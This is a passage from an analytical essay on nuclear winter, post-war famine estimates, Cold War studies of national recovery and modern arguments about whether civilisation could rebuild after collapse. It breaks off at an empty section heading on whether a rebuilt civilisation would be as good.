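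Evidence from real fires is inconclusive. Robock (2010), in *Nuclear winter*, accepted that nobody can test the whole theory, but argued that forest fires, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars support parts of it. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun heated it, so soot can lift itself once it is high enough. But when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the smoke stayed low and did not cause the wider cooling that Sagan and others had feared. Robock and Brian Zambri found no clear cooling in the temperature record after Japanese cities burned in 1945, but those fires may have sent up about 0.5 Tg of soot, which was probably too little to cause detectable cooling.

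The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt that every burning city would send most of its soot into the stratosphere, but it is weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia. The 150 Tg estimate for such a war implies that the fires would produce nearly 190 Tg of soot, if rain removed a fifth. If only 5 per cent of that reached the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulation, the amount there would still be about 10 Tg, twice that in the disputed India–Pakistan case.

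### The latest reviews

The US Congress asked for an independent review in 2021. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), proposed four war scenarios for future studies to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Its committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling from any scenario. Fallout was outside its remit.

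The committee found that the most uncertain parts of the chain were the fires and their smoke, and the response of food systems and societies. Little is known about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much of the smoke is soot or how much of it rain would remove. Most models of rising smoke cannot fully represent moisture and clouds. The errors also multiply, so if five quantities in the chain could each be half or double the best estimate, the amount of soot could be anything from one-32nd to 32 times the central figure.

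Some findings suggest that the worst published cases are too severe. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that the committee urged researchers at the launch to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

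*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) presented scientists as divided after the National Academies review. Robock and colleagues read the review as confirming the danger, and think the remaining question is how to model the effects better. The review committee did not go that far. It accepted that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere could disrupt farming around the world, but it did not judge how likely any given war was to put it there. It asked for organised comparisons between models, like those used to study global warming. Until those exist, the 5 Tg and 150 Tg soot scenarios are better read as test cases than as forecasts.

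The United Nations has begun its own review. In July 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 21 experts to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war at every scale, according to Onmanorama's *UN panel to examine effects of nuclear war* (2025). The panel met governments, scientists and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). It has highlighted what it calls "cascading" effects, such as failures that spread through supply chains, and will publish its results in 2027.

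### How many people could starve

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues made the best-known estimate of famine after nuclear war. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot and used the resulting weather in a model of maize, rice, soya and spring wheat. They used a separate model to estimate the catch from wild fisheries. They compared the calories available in each country with the number its people would need.

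| Soot | Assumed war | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 weapons of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
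| 150 Tg | 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and in the last the United States and its allies fight Russia. In every war, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the weapons kill. Crop calories fall by about 7 per cent over the first five years in the smallest war, and by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years of the largest.

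The last column depends heavily on what people do with the remaining food. Xia and her co-authors assumed international trade would stop, so countries with a surplus would keep it. For the figures in the table, they assumed people would eat half the grain that normally goes to livestock. They also tried cases in which farmers kept all their animals or killed them all. Within each country, they assumed part of the population would get enough food to live on, 1,911 calories a day, and counted everyone else as starving.

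The table uses the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion. Robock and colleagues now estimate that about 6 billion people would die after a 150 Tg war. They assume that people stop wasting food, eat all stored food within months and slaughter half the livestock in the first year.

The calculations leave out fallout, extra ultraviolet light and the loss of fertiliser, seeds, fuel and farm workers, all of which would raise these numbers. In the largest wars, spreading sea ice could also block ports. But the calculations assume that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places while the harvests fail, which makes the numbers too high. Assuming that all trade ends is also extreme, though not absurd. When India and Vietnam restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, the world price roughly tripled, even though the world had no shortage of rice.

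The estimates are most reliable on the direction of the effect and its rough size for a given amount of soot. In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran several crop models for the 5 Tg case and found that production of the four main crops fell by about 12 per cent in the first year. This is somewhat worse than the later study's average, but the world could survive either loss if it shared its food. The models are much less tested at 150 Tg. According to the National Academies, scientists have studied warming far more than sudden cooling, and know little about how quickly crops, livestock and fisheries would recover.

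In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State simulated maize at more than 38,000 locations. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes* called this the most comprehensive modelling so far of how nuclear war would affect farming. In the simulations, annual production fell by 7 per cent after a war that produced about 5 Tg of soot and by 80 per cent after the largest war. Damage from ultraviolet light could raise the loss after the largest war to 87 per cent. That damage would peak six to eight years after the war, when the sky was already clearing. Maize production took between 7 and 12 years to recover.

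### Growing food in the cold

Farmers and governments would try to limit the crop losses. In the Penn State study, planting faster-ripening maize raised production by about 10 per cent compared with making no change. The researchers suggested that countries prepare kits of suitable seed in advance, because there would be no time to breed and multiply it after a war.

Feeding grain to people instead of animals would help more at first. Animals eat roughly a third of the calories in the world's crops, so people could make up a 12 per cent crop loss by eating a little over a third of that feed. Slaughtering animals would also supply meat for a while. But after a 90 per cent loss there would be very little grain left to divert.

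Much of the work on more radical measures comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that helped with Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview for the UN panel. It studies what it calls resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight. Factories can make sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Farmers could move potatoes, wheat and other hardy crops to parts of the tropics that stay free of frost, and build simple greenhouses there.

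Seaweed is one of the better-studied options. Florian Jehn and colleagues found in 2024 that it would still grow in tropical seas after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. Within about nine months, new farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs. Because seaweed contains so much iodine, people could eat only part of it, and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel.

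In another 2024 study, Morgan Rivers and colleagues concluded that rationing, crop relocation, resilient foods and continued trade could together greatly reduce the famine, even after the largest war. This is a serious objection to treating 5 billion deaths as a forecast, because it suggests that the death toll would depend on human decisions as much as on the climate.

But the measures need much of what a nuclear war would destroy. Seaweed farms need huge amounts of rope, boats and fuel. Sugar factories need spare parts, electricity and engineers. Moving crops between continents needs seed, fertiliser, ships and governments that let other people use their land. All of this would have to happen within months, and people would need stored food in the meantime, which many countries do not have. The shortages and management failures that threatened industrial recovery would also threaten emergency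 food. Resilient foods look most promising after a regional war that left most of the world's industry and trade undamaged.

The same dependence appears in older plans. Ayres's 1965 countermeasures included stockpiles, imports and synthetic diets. Imports were a reasonable choice when the danger was fallout on American fields, but they would be much harder to find if harvests also failed in the exporting countries.

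### What happens to the recovery forecasts

Earlier analysts expected food to run short until transport was working and farms had fuel again. Nuclear winter would make the shortage last for years, however well the survivors managed. If a country had four months of food in store, it could make up for a 12 per cent fall in its harvest for almost three years, a 50 per cent fall for eight months, or a 90 per cent fall for less than five months. To get through five years of harvests at half their normal level, it would need to store two and a half years' food before the war.

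Rebuilding would also be slower, because the same workers and machines would produce less. In the worked example of Winter's race, where 0.25 units of capital survive and fixed claims are 0.1, a lasting loss of a quarter of output at every level of capital raises the stocks needed from 3.6 months to about 15. The industrial models omit this loss. Dresch and Baum's modelled economy grew fastest between its third and fifth years, when crops after a 150 Tg war would be close to their worst.

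The loss of outside help may matter even more. After a large release of soot, countries that the war had not hit would be short of food too. Australia and New Zealand do relatively well in the simulations because they have small populations and large farm surpluses, and the ocean around them keeps them warmer. They could feed some people elsewhere, but not the United States or Europe, and their own farms depend on imported fuel and machinery. Stoutland and colleagues found that researchers have done little modelling of how a nuclear war would affect the economies of countries it did not hit.

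How far this overturns an older forecast depends on the attack it assumed. A strike on missile silos in open country would raise a lot of dust but burn few cities, so the old expectation of a mild and temporary cooling could still be roughly right. The heavy attacks on cities that RAND and the Stanford Research Institute studied would burn far more fuel. For those attacks, the claim that food would be plentiful no longer has good support, though the size of the shortage is uncertain. Survivors might face a few poor harvests if the Los Alamos group is right about how little soot rises, but if Toon and Robock are right, most of them would starve within the time the models allowed for factories to recover.

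## Why official verdicts leaned towards recovery

By the late 1970s, analysts had produced hundreds of reports on recovery. Their assumptions and results conflicted, but reviewers still found a favourable verdict in them. In 1978 Howard Berger assessed 94 studies for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Their "overwhelming conclusion", he wrote, was that enough resources would survive a large Soviet attack for the economy to be viable. He did not necessarily agree, and, as Greene and colleagues reported, he pointed out that most of the studies had not considered attacks designed to make the economy unviable.

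The 1979 review concluded that years of research had failed to reveal "any single factor that would preclude recovery", but that there was "no way to prove that the nation could survive and recover". The first conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

### Six obstacles, taken one at a time

Greene and colleagues divided the obstacles to recovery into six kinds: epidemics, economic breakdown, late radiation effects, ecological damage, genetic damage, and shortages of food, water and shelter. They considered separately whether each would stop recovery. They thought epidemics unlikely, for example, partly because diseases such as cholera and yellow fever no longer existed in the United States, and partly because factories that made detergent enzymes could switch to penicillin. They were least sure about the economy, where they thought management might be the hardest barrier.

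This method works well against a claim that a single effect would make recovery impossible. Many popular fears about radiation were of this kind, and research had refuted several of them. But a country has to overcome every obstacle, and finding that no single one rules out recovery means only that the country has some chance of overcoming each one.

If the country had a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle, and success against one did not affect the others, its chance of overcoming all six would be 53 per cent (0.9⁶). If each chance were 50 per cent, the overall chance would be less than 2 per cent, even though no single factor precluded recovery. Greene and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their finding is compatible with both cases.

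The obstacles would also affect one another, which could make the overall chance higher or lower.

| Assumption about the six obstacles | Chance of overcoming all six |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent each, independent | 53 per cent |
| 90 per cent each, and the country overcomes either all or none | 90 per cent |
| 90 per cent each, and the country never fails at more than one | 40 per cent |
| 80 per cent each, independent | 26 per cent |

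The second row could describe a country where everything depends on whether a competent government survives. The last row shows what could happen if the obstacles competed for the same resources. An analyst who studies epidemics separately may assume that doctors have food and that lorries have fuel to deliver medicine. If shortages elsewhere reduce the chance of overcoming each obstacle from 90 to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls by half. Greene and colleagues knew that the obstacles were not independent but, like Kahn's team twenty years earlier, did not combine them into an overall estimate.

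### Leaving out behaviour and politics

Greene and colleagues considered two more obstacles, a breakdown in how people behave and political disorganisation. Experts disagreed about how likely these were. Greene and colleagues found the evidence "unconvincing", so they left both off the list and advised planners to consider them as part of each of the other obstacles.

That is reasonable in principle, since behaviour affects everything from rationing to factory work. But the economic studies they relied on assumed that management would be effective and that workers would be as productive and willing as in peacetime. In practice, the risk that people or governments would fail counted as zero. In the example with six independent obstacles, each with a 90 per cent chance of being overcome, adding a seventh with an even chance reduces the overall chance from 53 to 27 per cent.

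Weak evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is small, especially when few people have looked for it. About half of the civil defence agency's reports on recovery were about radiation. Greene and colleagues wrote that the major unanswered questions were human behaviour, political disorganisation and restarting the economy, and that these had received "relatively little attention". So the problems they considered most serious had the least influence on their finding. They also doubted that general research on behaviour or the political system would have practical value, because its aims were hard to define.

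### The mill that could not reopen

Brown had raised the problem of interacting obstacles in his 1968 report for the Office of Civil Defense. Studies of a single institution, such as the oil industry, had generally found no insurmountable problem. But they usually assumed that the government was intact, credit was available, and prices and wages were already settled. Brown compared a damaged society to a patient who might survive any one of influenza, tuberculosis or a heart attack, but not all three at once.

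To show how such problems could block one another, he imagined an undamaged textile mill in a small Tennessee town, four weeks after a 2,000-megaton attack on cities. Most city people had escaped, and the country as a whole had enough food. The town's population had grown from 40,000 to 150,000, so labour was plentiful, but nobody would work for money when a can of corn traded for about $70. The banks were closed. The owner did not know what supplies he could get, what they would cost or who would buy his cloth. He could not tell whether his own firm or any other was solvent, so he could neither give nor expect credit. He asked the local authorities for help, and they looked to the state and federal governments, which had lost most of their staff because they could pay only in nearly worthless currency.

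An input-output model would count this mill as fully working capacity. Brown chose grim developments on purpose, so his story shows how recovery could stall but not how likely that would be. He also described optimists who expected the central government to regain its authority within a year or two.

The 1979 congressional study at the Atomic Archive went further, saying that the speed of economic recovery, and even whether a genuine recovery was possible, seemed "beyond calculation". It noted that effects can combine, as at Hiroshima, where fires burned out of control because the blast had destroyed fire stations. The study had no reliable way to estimate how likely such combinations were. It also acknowledged that its calculations assumed the war would end after one attack. A few more weapons, used just as survivors were trying to restore an economy, could destroy the new centres of population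 and government.

An appendix on calculations by the Defense Department and other agencies, also at the Atomic Archive, states more bluntly that the issues surrounding national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis". Even the agencies' estimates of deaths ranged from 35 to 77 per cent of the American population for an attack on military and economic targets with people still in their home areas.

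Greene and colleagues thought the congressional study had less impact because its findings were indeterminate. But they also wrote in their own review that nobody could prove or disprove recovery, so the two groups differed more in emphasis than in what they knew.

### Sponsors, plans and things that analysts could count

The civil defence agency paid for the 1979 review, and Greene had worked for its predecessor. He and his co-authors took their list of obstacles from the 1967 symposium and expanded it along the lines of his earlier report, *The Case for Civil Defense*. They interviewed more than 40 specialists, many of whom had spent years on recovery research, and found that they generally believed such work was critical to national security.

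A sponsor defending a planning budget has little use for a verdict that recovery is either impossible or certain. The most useful verdict is that recovery is possible but needs more preparation, which is roughly what Greene and colleagues concluded. Brown's grim story served a similar purpose, because he used it to argue for much more research. The Office of Civil Defense approved his report for publication, which is evidence that the Office did not simply pay for optimism.

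As a safeguard, the reviewers also suggested that a respected, nonpartisan scientific organisation should investigate possible catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons, and that the agency developing the weapons should pay for it. One reason was that the public would then trust the results.

Critics of civil defence emphasised different effects. The Cato Institute's *Social Economic Effects Nuclear War* starts from casualties and physical destruction but concentrates on damage to economic and political structures. The 1979 list included economic breakdown but not political disorganisation.

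Oakes (1993) argued in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* that civil defence in the 1950s was meant to persuade Americans that they could survive a nuclear war, so that they would accept deterrence. This may explain how officials presented the research, but it does not show that contractors adjusted their results.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied "fantasy documents", his term for plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. According to Mauro F. Guillén's review (2001), organisations write such plans largely to reassure others, and they liken an unfamiliar disaster to familiar ones, such as floods, so that deep uncertainty looks like an acceptable risk. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war set out who would replace dead managers and what transport they could use, but members of Congress questioned whether anyone would be left to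 write or read letters.

Greene and colleagues calculated that radiation might add 2 in 10,000 to a survivor's yearly risk of dying from cancer, about the same as the risk of driving 12,000 miles or spending five hours rock climbing. The comparison put the cancer risk in proportion, but it didn't show whether the survivors would have a working economy. Clarke traced fantasy documents to conflicts among agencies, courts, protest groups and the press, not to powerful people alone. This fits the 1979 review, which answered opponents of civil defence as well as serving a sponsor.

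Eden attributes the neglect of fire to an organisational frame, which Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, summarises as a way of seeing that determines which problems an organisation recognises and how it tries to solve them. Early choices last because later staff inherit the methods. This explanation does not require any wish to reassure. Hughes himself suspected that officials did have a motive, fearing that citizens would oppose nuclear weapons if they knew about the fires, but he offered this as something he could imagine and gave no direct evidence.

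Eden wrote about military planners, but her account also fits recovery research. Analysts had lists of factories and tables of what each industry bought, but nothing comparable for trust or political authority. In her biography of Kahn, Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi called the study of nuclear war an "intuitive science", because nobody had experienced one and analysts had to rely on simulation and judgement. Economists interviewed for the 1979 review warned that computer models could create an illusion of accuracy and divert attention from matters the models could not handle, such as solvency and legal disputes.

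The difficulty of measurement probably explains more of the omissions than sponsorship does. Sastry and colleagues opposed civil defence and reached very pessimistic conclusions, but they too omitted fallout from their simulation and psychological effects from their standard runs, because they could not represent either reliably. Sponsorship may better explain which findings reached the public and how they were worded.

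### What happened to the caveats

Many of the analysts were careful. Kahn, Winter, and Dresch and Baum all attached clear warnings to their results, but civil defence officials gave the public a simpler message.

In 1981, the Federal Emergency Management Agency sent more than 5,000 civil defence offices 15 ready-made newspaper articles for local papers to print in a crisis (Zuckerman 1982, *The Last Picture Show*). According to the last article, the facts showed "with fair certainty" that, with reasonable protective measures, the United States could survive a nuclear attack and recover "within a relatively few years". Two years earlier, Greene and colleagues had offered the agency no such certainty, and had thought that a full return to prewar conditions would take several decades.

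The articles had a practical purpose, because people who believe survival is impossible may not bother to take shelter. The agency estimated that the articles and its television films could save 8 to 12 per cent of the population. Saving those lives might justify some simplification in an emergency, but not using the same claim to decide how much risk of war to accept.

Greene and colleagues, who were not officials, also overstated the case for recovery. They called management the great unknown in their summary but "America's forte" in their recommendations. They also concluded that the argument that nuclear war could end civilisation "does not stand up" to objective examination. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they had written that nobody could prove the country would recover.

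### Where the pessimists went wrong

Greene and colleagues complained that supporters of civil defence had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the country could recover, while opponents never had to prove that it could not. The complaint was fair for food stocks and radiation meters, which can be worth buying even if recovery is uncertain, because they would help whoever survived. But anyone proposing a decision that makes war more likely should have to show that the country could recover from such a war.

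Some pessimistic claims were wrong. In December 1945 the physicist Hans Bethe reassured a Senate committee that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. People later feared that fallout would kill birds and let insects multiply without limit. Research showed that insects would receive far more of one type of radiation than birds, and that birds are not the only check on insect numbers.

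Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group opposed to nuclear weapons, stated in a publication that Zuckerman quoted that "there is no effective civil defense" and that an attack would kill even people in shelters. In the government calculations, evacuating cities before an attack on military and economic targets reduced deaths from 35–77 per cent of the population to 10–43 per cent. Those figures assume that the evacuation works, which critics had good reason to doubt, but the figures do not support a flat claim that protection is useless.

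Zuckerman also described a study by two government researchers who proposed sending older people out of shelters first, because they would lose fewer years of life to radiation. A newspaper columnist mocked the idea, and the founder of the Gray Panthers, a campaign group for older people, called it shocking. Neither reaction was evidence that the plan wouldn't reduce cancers.

Pessimists may also have had reasons to want recovery to be impossible. Greene and colleagues suspected this, but gave no evidence of what their critics thought. Such a motive would not refute a pessimistic forecast, just as a civil defence contract does not refute an optimistic one.

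The most extreme claim was that nuclear war would certainly end the human species. Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) did much to spread the fear of extinction, accepted that extinction was uncertain, but argued that nobody had the right to risk it and that people should therefore act as though it were certain. Kahn's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984) listed ideas to drop from the policy debate, the first of which was the call to halt the arms race for the sake of mankind's redemption, which Kahn associated with Schell. Schell's rule is about how to act, and using it as a forecast would overstate the evidence. Even in the highest famine estimate made in 2022, for a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, about a billion people would have food two years later.

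The pessimists were closer to the truth about climate, but they feared dust when the greater danger was smoke. Greene and colleagues had expected researchers to think of new ways a nuclear war might cause catastrophe, and had advised taking seriously any that had some basis.

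## Present-day claims that civilisation would recover from collapse

Cold War officials asked whether the United States would recover because they had to make decisions about shelters and deterrence. Philosophers who later asked whether humanity would recover were concerned with future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between those two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that, for anyone who accepts this, whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild matters greatly in practice. If they never did, the war that killed 99 per cent could be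 nearly as bad in the long run as extinction.

Writers on this subject often use "recovery" for three different claims:

- The species survives, because enough people stay alive and have children.
- Industry returns, and people regain roughly today's technology and output.
- A civilisation of comparable worth returns, with lives and prospects about as good as those that people lost.

Evidence for one kind of recovery may be weak evidence for another. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an online essay, notes that recovery has no standard definition and defines it as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. A cruel dictatorship with nuclear weapons would meet that definition, so the essay treats flourishing as a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover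 from it. People may still recover from a collapse that lasts for centuries, and they could recover from a collapse but remain permanently disempowered.

### Whether the species would survive

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that a collapse would have to be worldwide to threaten humanity's future. He noted that even the Black Death did not end European civilisation. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) published a much more detailed online analysis of whether a collapse would wipe out humanity within decades. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems failing at once for more than six months. She considered three disasters that might cause one.

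| Killed by the disaster | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

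She began by estimating the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. Leftover food and goods would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year, or a much smaller number for up to a decade or more. People could use that time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expected at least a tenth of them to be able to continue. She also looked at European explorers who had starved in places where local people lived well, and found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the knowledge the explorers had lacked.

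This claim is about the species, and it allows for billions of further deaths. Rodriguez doubted that the mildest disaster would cause a worldwide collapse. If it did, she expected hunger and fighting to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, a loss of at least 97 per cent.

Rodriguez then calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are N groups of survivors, each with an independent chance p of dying out, the chance that all die out is pᴺ. Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. But she thought 90 per cent was the highest reasonable estimate for groups of that size, which lowers the chance of extinction to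 about 1 in 5,000.

The reasoning behind the 1979 review's "no single factor" finding was weak because a country has to overcome every obstacle to recover. The claim that humanity would survive is much easier to defend, since only one group needs to succeed. But the tiny probabilities of extinction depend on the groups' fates being independent. If one cause has a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlation would make her results too optimistic, and that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent.

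Two readers who commented on her analysis disagreed about the mildest case much as Cold War analysts had. One reasoned that if half the population died and nothing else was damaged, each survivor would have twice as much stored food and good farmland, so a near-total failure of food and power made no sense. The other thought that workers in critical industries would stay at home for fear of the disease, and had found that soldiers probably could not replace them. The first argument resembles the industrial models, which counted surviving assets, while the second is closer to Nordlie's prediction that people would put their families before their jobs.

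The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that most deaths in a very large disaster would come from the breakdown of society that followed. People cooperate partly because they expect to need one another's good opinion later, and that opinion matters less when they may not live long. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to stay alive. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in things that thieves could take.

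Hanson also thought the largest disasters deserved the most attention. He used a power law,

P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

where the left side is the chance of a disaster that kills more than s people, k is a constant and α describes how quickly that chance falls as s rises. Published estimates put α at about 0.41 for wars, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times as rare. If that pattern holds for wars larger than any in the record, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest ones.

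In Hanson's illustration, only one in fifty of the people alive just after an extreme disaster survives the social collapse, though he called that part of his model speculative. That survival rate would leave 16,000 people in Rodriguez's worst case, which is consistent with her guess that natural shocks would reduce the survivors to tens of thousands. Hanson assumed that humanity could continue from 100 people living close together, but might need many thousands if they were scattered and could not reach one another.

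### Whether industry would return

Ord thought it likely that survivors could re-establish civilisation, since isolated peoples had already established it at least seven times. Survivors would also have tools, domesticated plants and animals, and proof that civilisation was possible. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), citing the rapid rebuilding of Hiroshima as one example. His quick estimates of the chance of recovery were about 95 per cent if survivors had accessible coal and 90 per cent if they did not.

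In a follow-up draft written in 2019 and 2020 but posted more than two years later, Rodriguez tried to calculate the chance. She assumed survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return quickly wherever the climate allowed, because people in several regions had invented it independently within a few thousand years of the climate becoming stable about 11,700 years ago.

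Industry is harder to judge because it has developed independently only once. By the eighteenth century, ideas travelled so easily that Britain's methods spread before anyone else could invent them, so this single case does not show that industrialisation is rare. Rome and Song dynasty China may have come close, but their growth stalled, and historians disagree about whether they were unlucky or lacked something essential.

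Rodriguez therefore used two guesses for the average wait between farming and industry: 10,000 years, roughly what it took the first time, and a pessimistic 90,000. She then estimated how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

| What would differ the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
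| Knowledge in books and surviving objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the waits by these speeds gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. The factor for institutions has the largest effect, and Rodriguez called it very speculative. Cold War forecasts also depended most on what analysts knew least about. Without the factor for institutions, the combined speed would be about 0.5 to 9 times the original, so industry could take longer to return than it took to develop.

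She then compared these waits with the risk of extinction from natural causes. If recovery and extinction can each happen at any time, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + λT)

where T is the average number of years until recovery and λ is the chance of extinction in any one year. Her published figures fit this formula closely. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the natural risk was probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. With that rate, her waits give a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. With a rate of 1 in 14,000, the highest that the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* plausibly allows, the pessimistic waits give only 32 to 93 per cent.

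The formula assumes that people will rebuild industry if they last long enough. If there were no risk of extinction, it would give a 100 per cent chance of recovery, however long recovery took. It cannot represent a society that survives indefinitely without industrialising, just as Dresch and Baum's model could not represent an economy that stagnated. The 97 per cent is therefore the chance that natural extinction does not come first, and the chance of recovery could be lower. A small or weakened population might also face a higher risk of extinction than humanity has faced in the past.

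Surviving knowledge is the best reason to expect that rebuilding civilisation would be faster than building it the first time. Rodriguez counted 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Books in dry places could last for centuries. But people have lost skills even with examples in front of them. Builders largely forgot how to make concrete for well over a thousand years while the Pantheon's concrete dome stood in Rome, and islanders in Vanuatu stopped being able to build seagoing canoes. Small populations lose skills more easily because they have fewer good teachers and fewer pupils who surpass their teachers.

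Hanson thought books would do little for a very small group, because 100 people cannot run an industrial economy. He expected them to start again as hunter-gatherers and retrace the path of their ancestors, returning to today's population and productivity within about 20,000 years. The number of survivors may explain why Rodriguez's estimates are shorter, since millions of people could specialise enough to use a chemistry textbook.

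Climate change could weaken the argument from farming. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill as finding it hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to collapse, because richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer less. By the time Rodriguez posted her draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Both could be right, because a rich country with modern seed and irrigation might cope with a climate in which survivors with hand tools could not restart farming.

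### Depleted resources and repeated collapses

Most of the iron people have mined is still above ground, and Ord pointed out that reforging old railings is much easier than smelting ore. Coal and oil cannot be reused once burned, and much of the phosphorus in fertiliser washes away. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, though survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, with more chemical processing.

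Ord thought that abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. Rodriguez cited North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States. In 2018 it produced about 100 million tonnes of coal, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. This is good evidence that plenty of accessible coal remains, but the mine relies on huge modern machines that survivors probably could not run. They would also need enough coal to build the machines before they could mine at anything like that rate.

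The online discussion *irrecoverable collapse* is gloomier, arguing that industry could not return by its original path once the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. It leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal. Charcoal burns hotter and is renewable, but making it takes a lot of wood and land. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's work and wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thought an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. Hanson gave depletion little weight because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. His evidence came from economies that could trade for what they lacked, so it may not apply to the first society to reindustrialise.

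Rodriguez thought there might be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but was much less sure there would be enough to rebuild many times. Commenters on *fruit picking as an existential risk* discussed the same problem, that each civilisation uses up resources the next one would need. On MacAskill's figures, if the first recovery used up the accessible coal, the chance of recovering from three collapses in a row would be about 77 per cent (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). This assumes the chance falls only once, but later societies might also run short of other materials.

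Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation uses a fixed amount of resources each year and collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. After some dormant years, part of the original stock returns and the civilisation becomes active again. They ran the model 200 times for each of ten imagined futures.

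In one future, "Living with the Land", the civilisation starts with a stock of 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years, then gets back 60 units, which last 24 years before the next collapse. Over 1,000 years, it is active for about 38 per cent of the time. If half the original stock came back each time, it would be active for about 60 per cent.

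Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Blanco and colleagues had set both depletion and disasters to zero in the two that never collapsed. In most of the others, the rate of depletion and the share of resources that returned had the greatest influence. Blanco and colleagues concluded that using fewer resources might do at least as much to avoid collapse as preventing disasters.

The model can't support that conclusion about the real world, because its parameters are "not based on empirical observation". It also can't estimate the chance of recovery, because the civilisation always becomes active again after a set delay. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, since resources return on schedule even if no one still knows how to use them. The model is more useful for showing that a civilisation could recover many times and still spend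 most of its history in collapse.

### Whether the new civilisation would be as good

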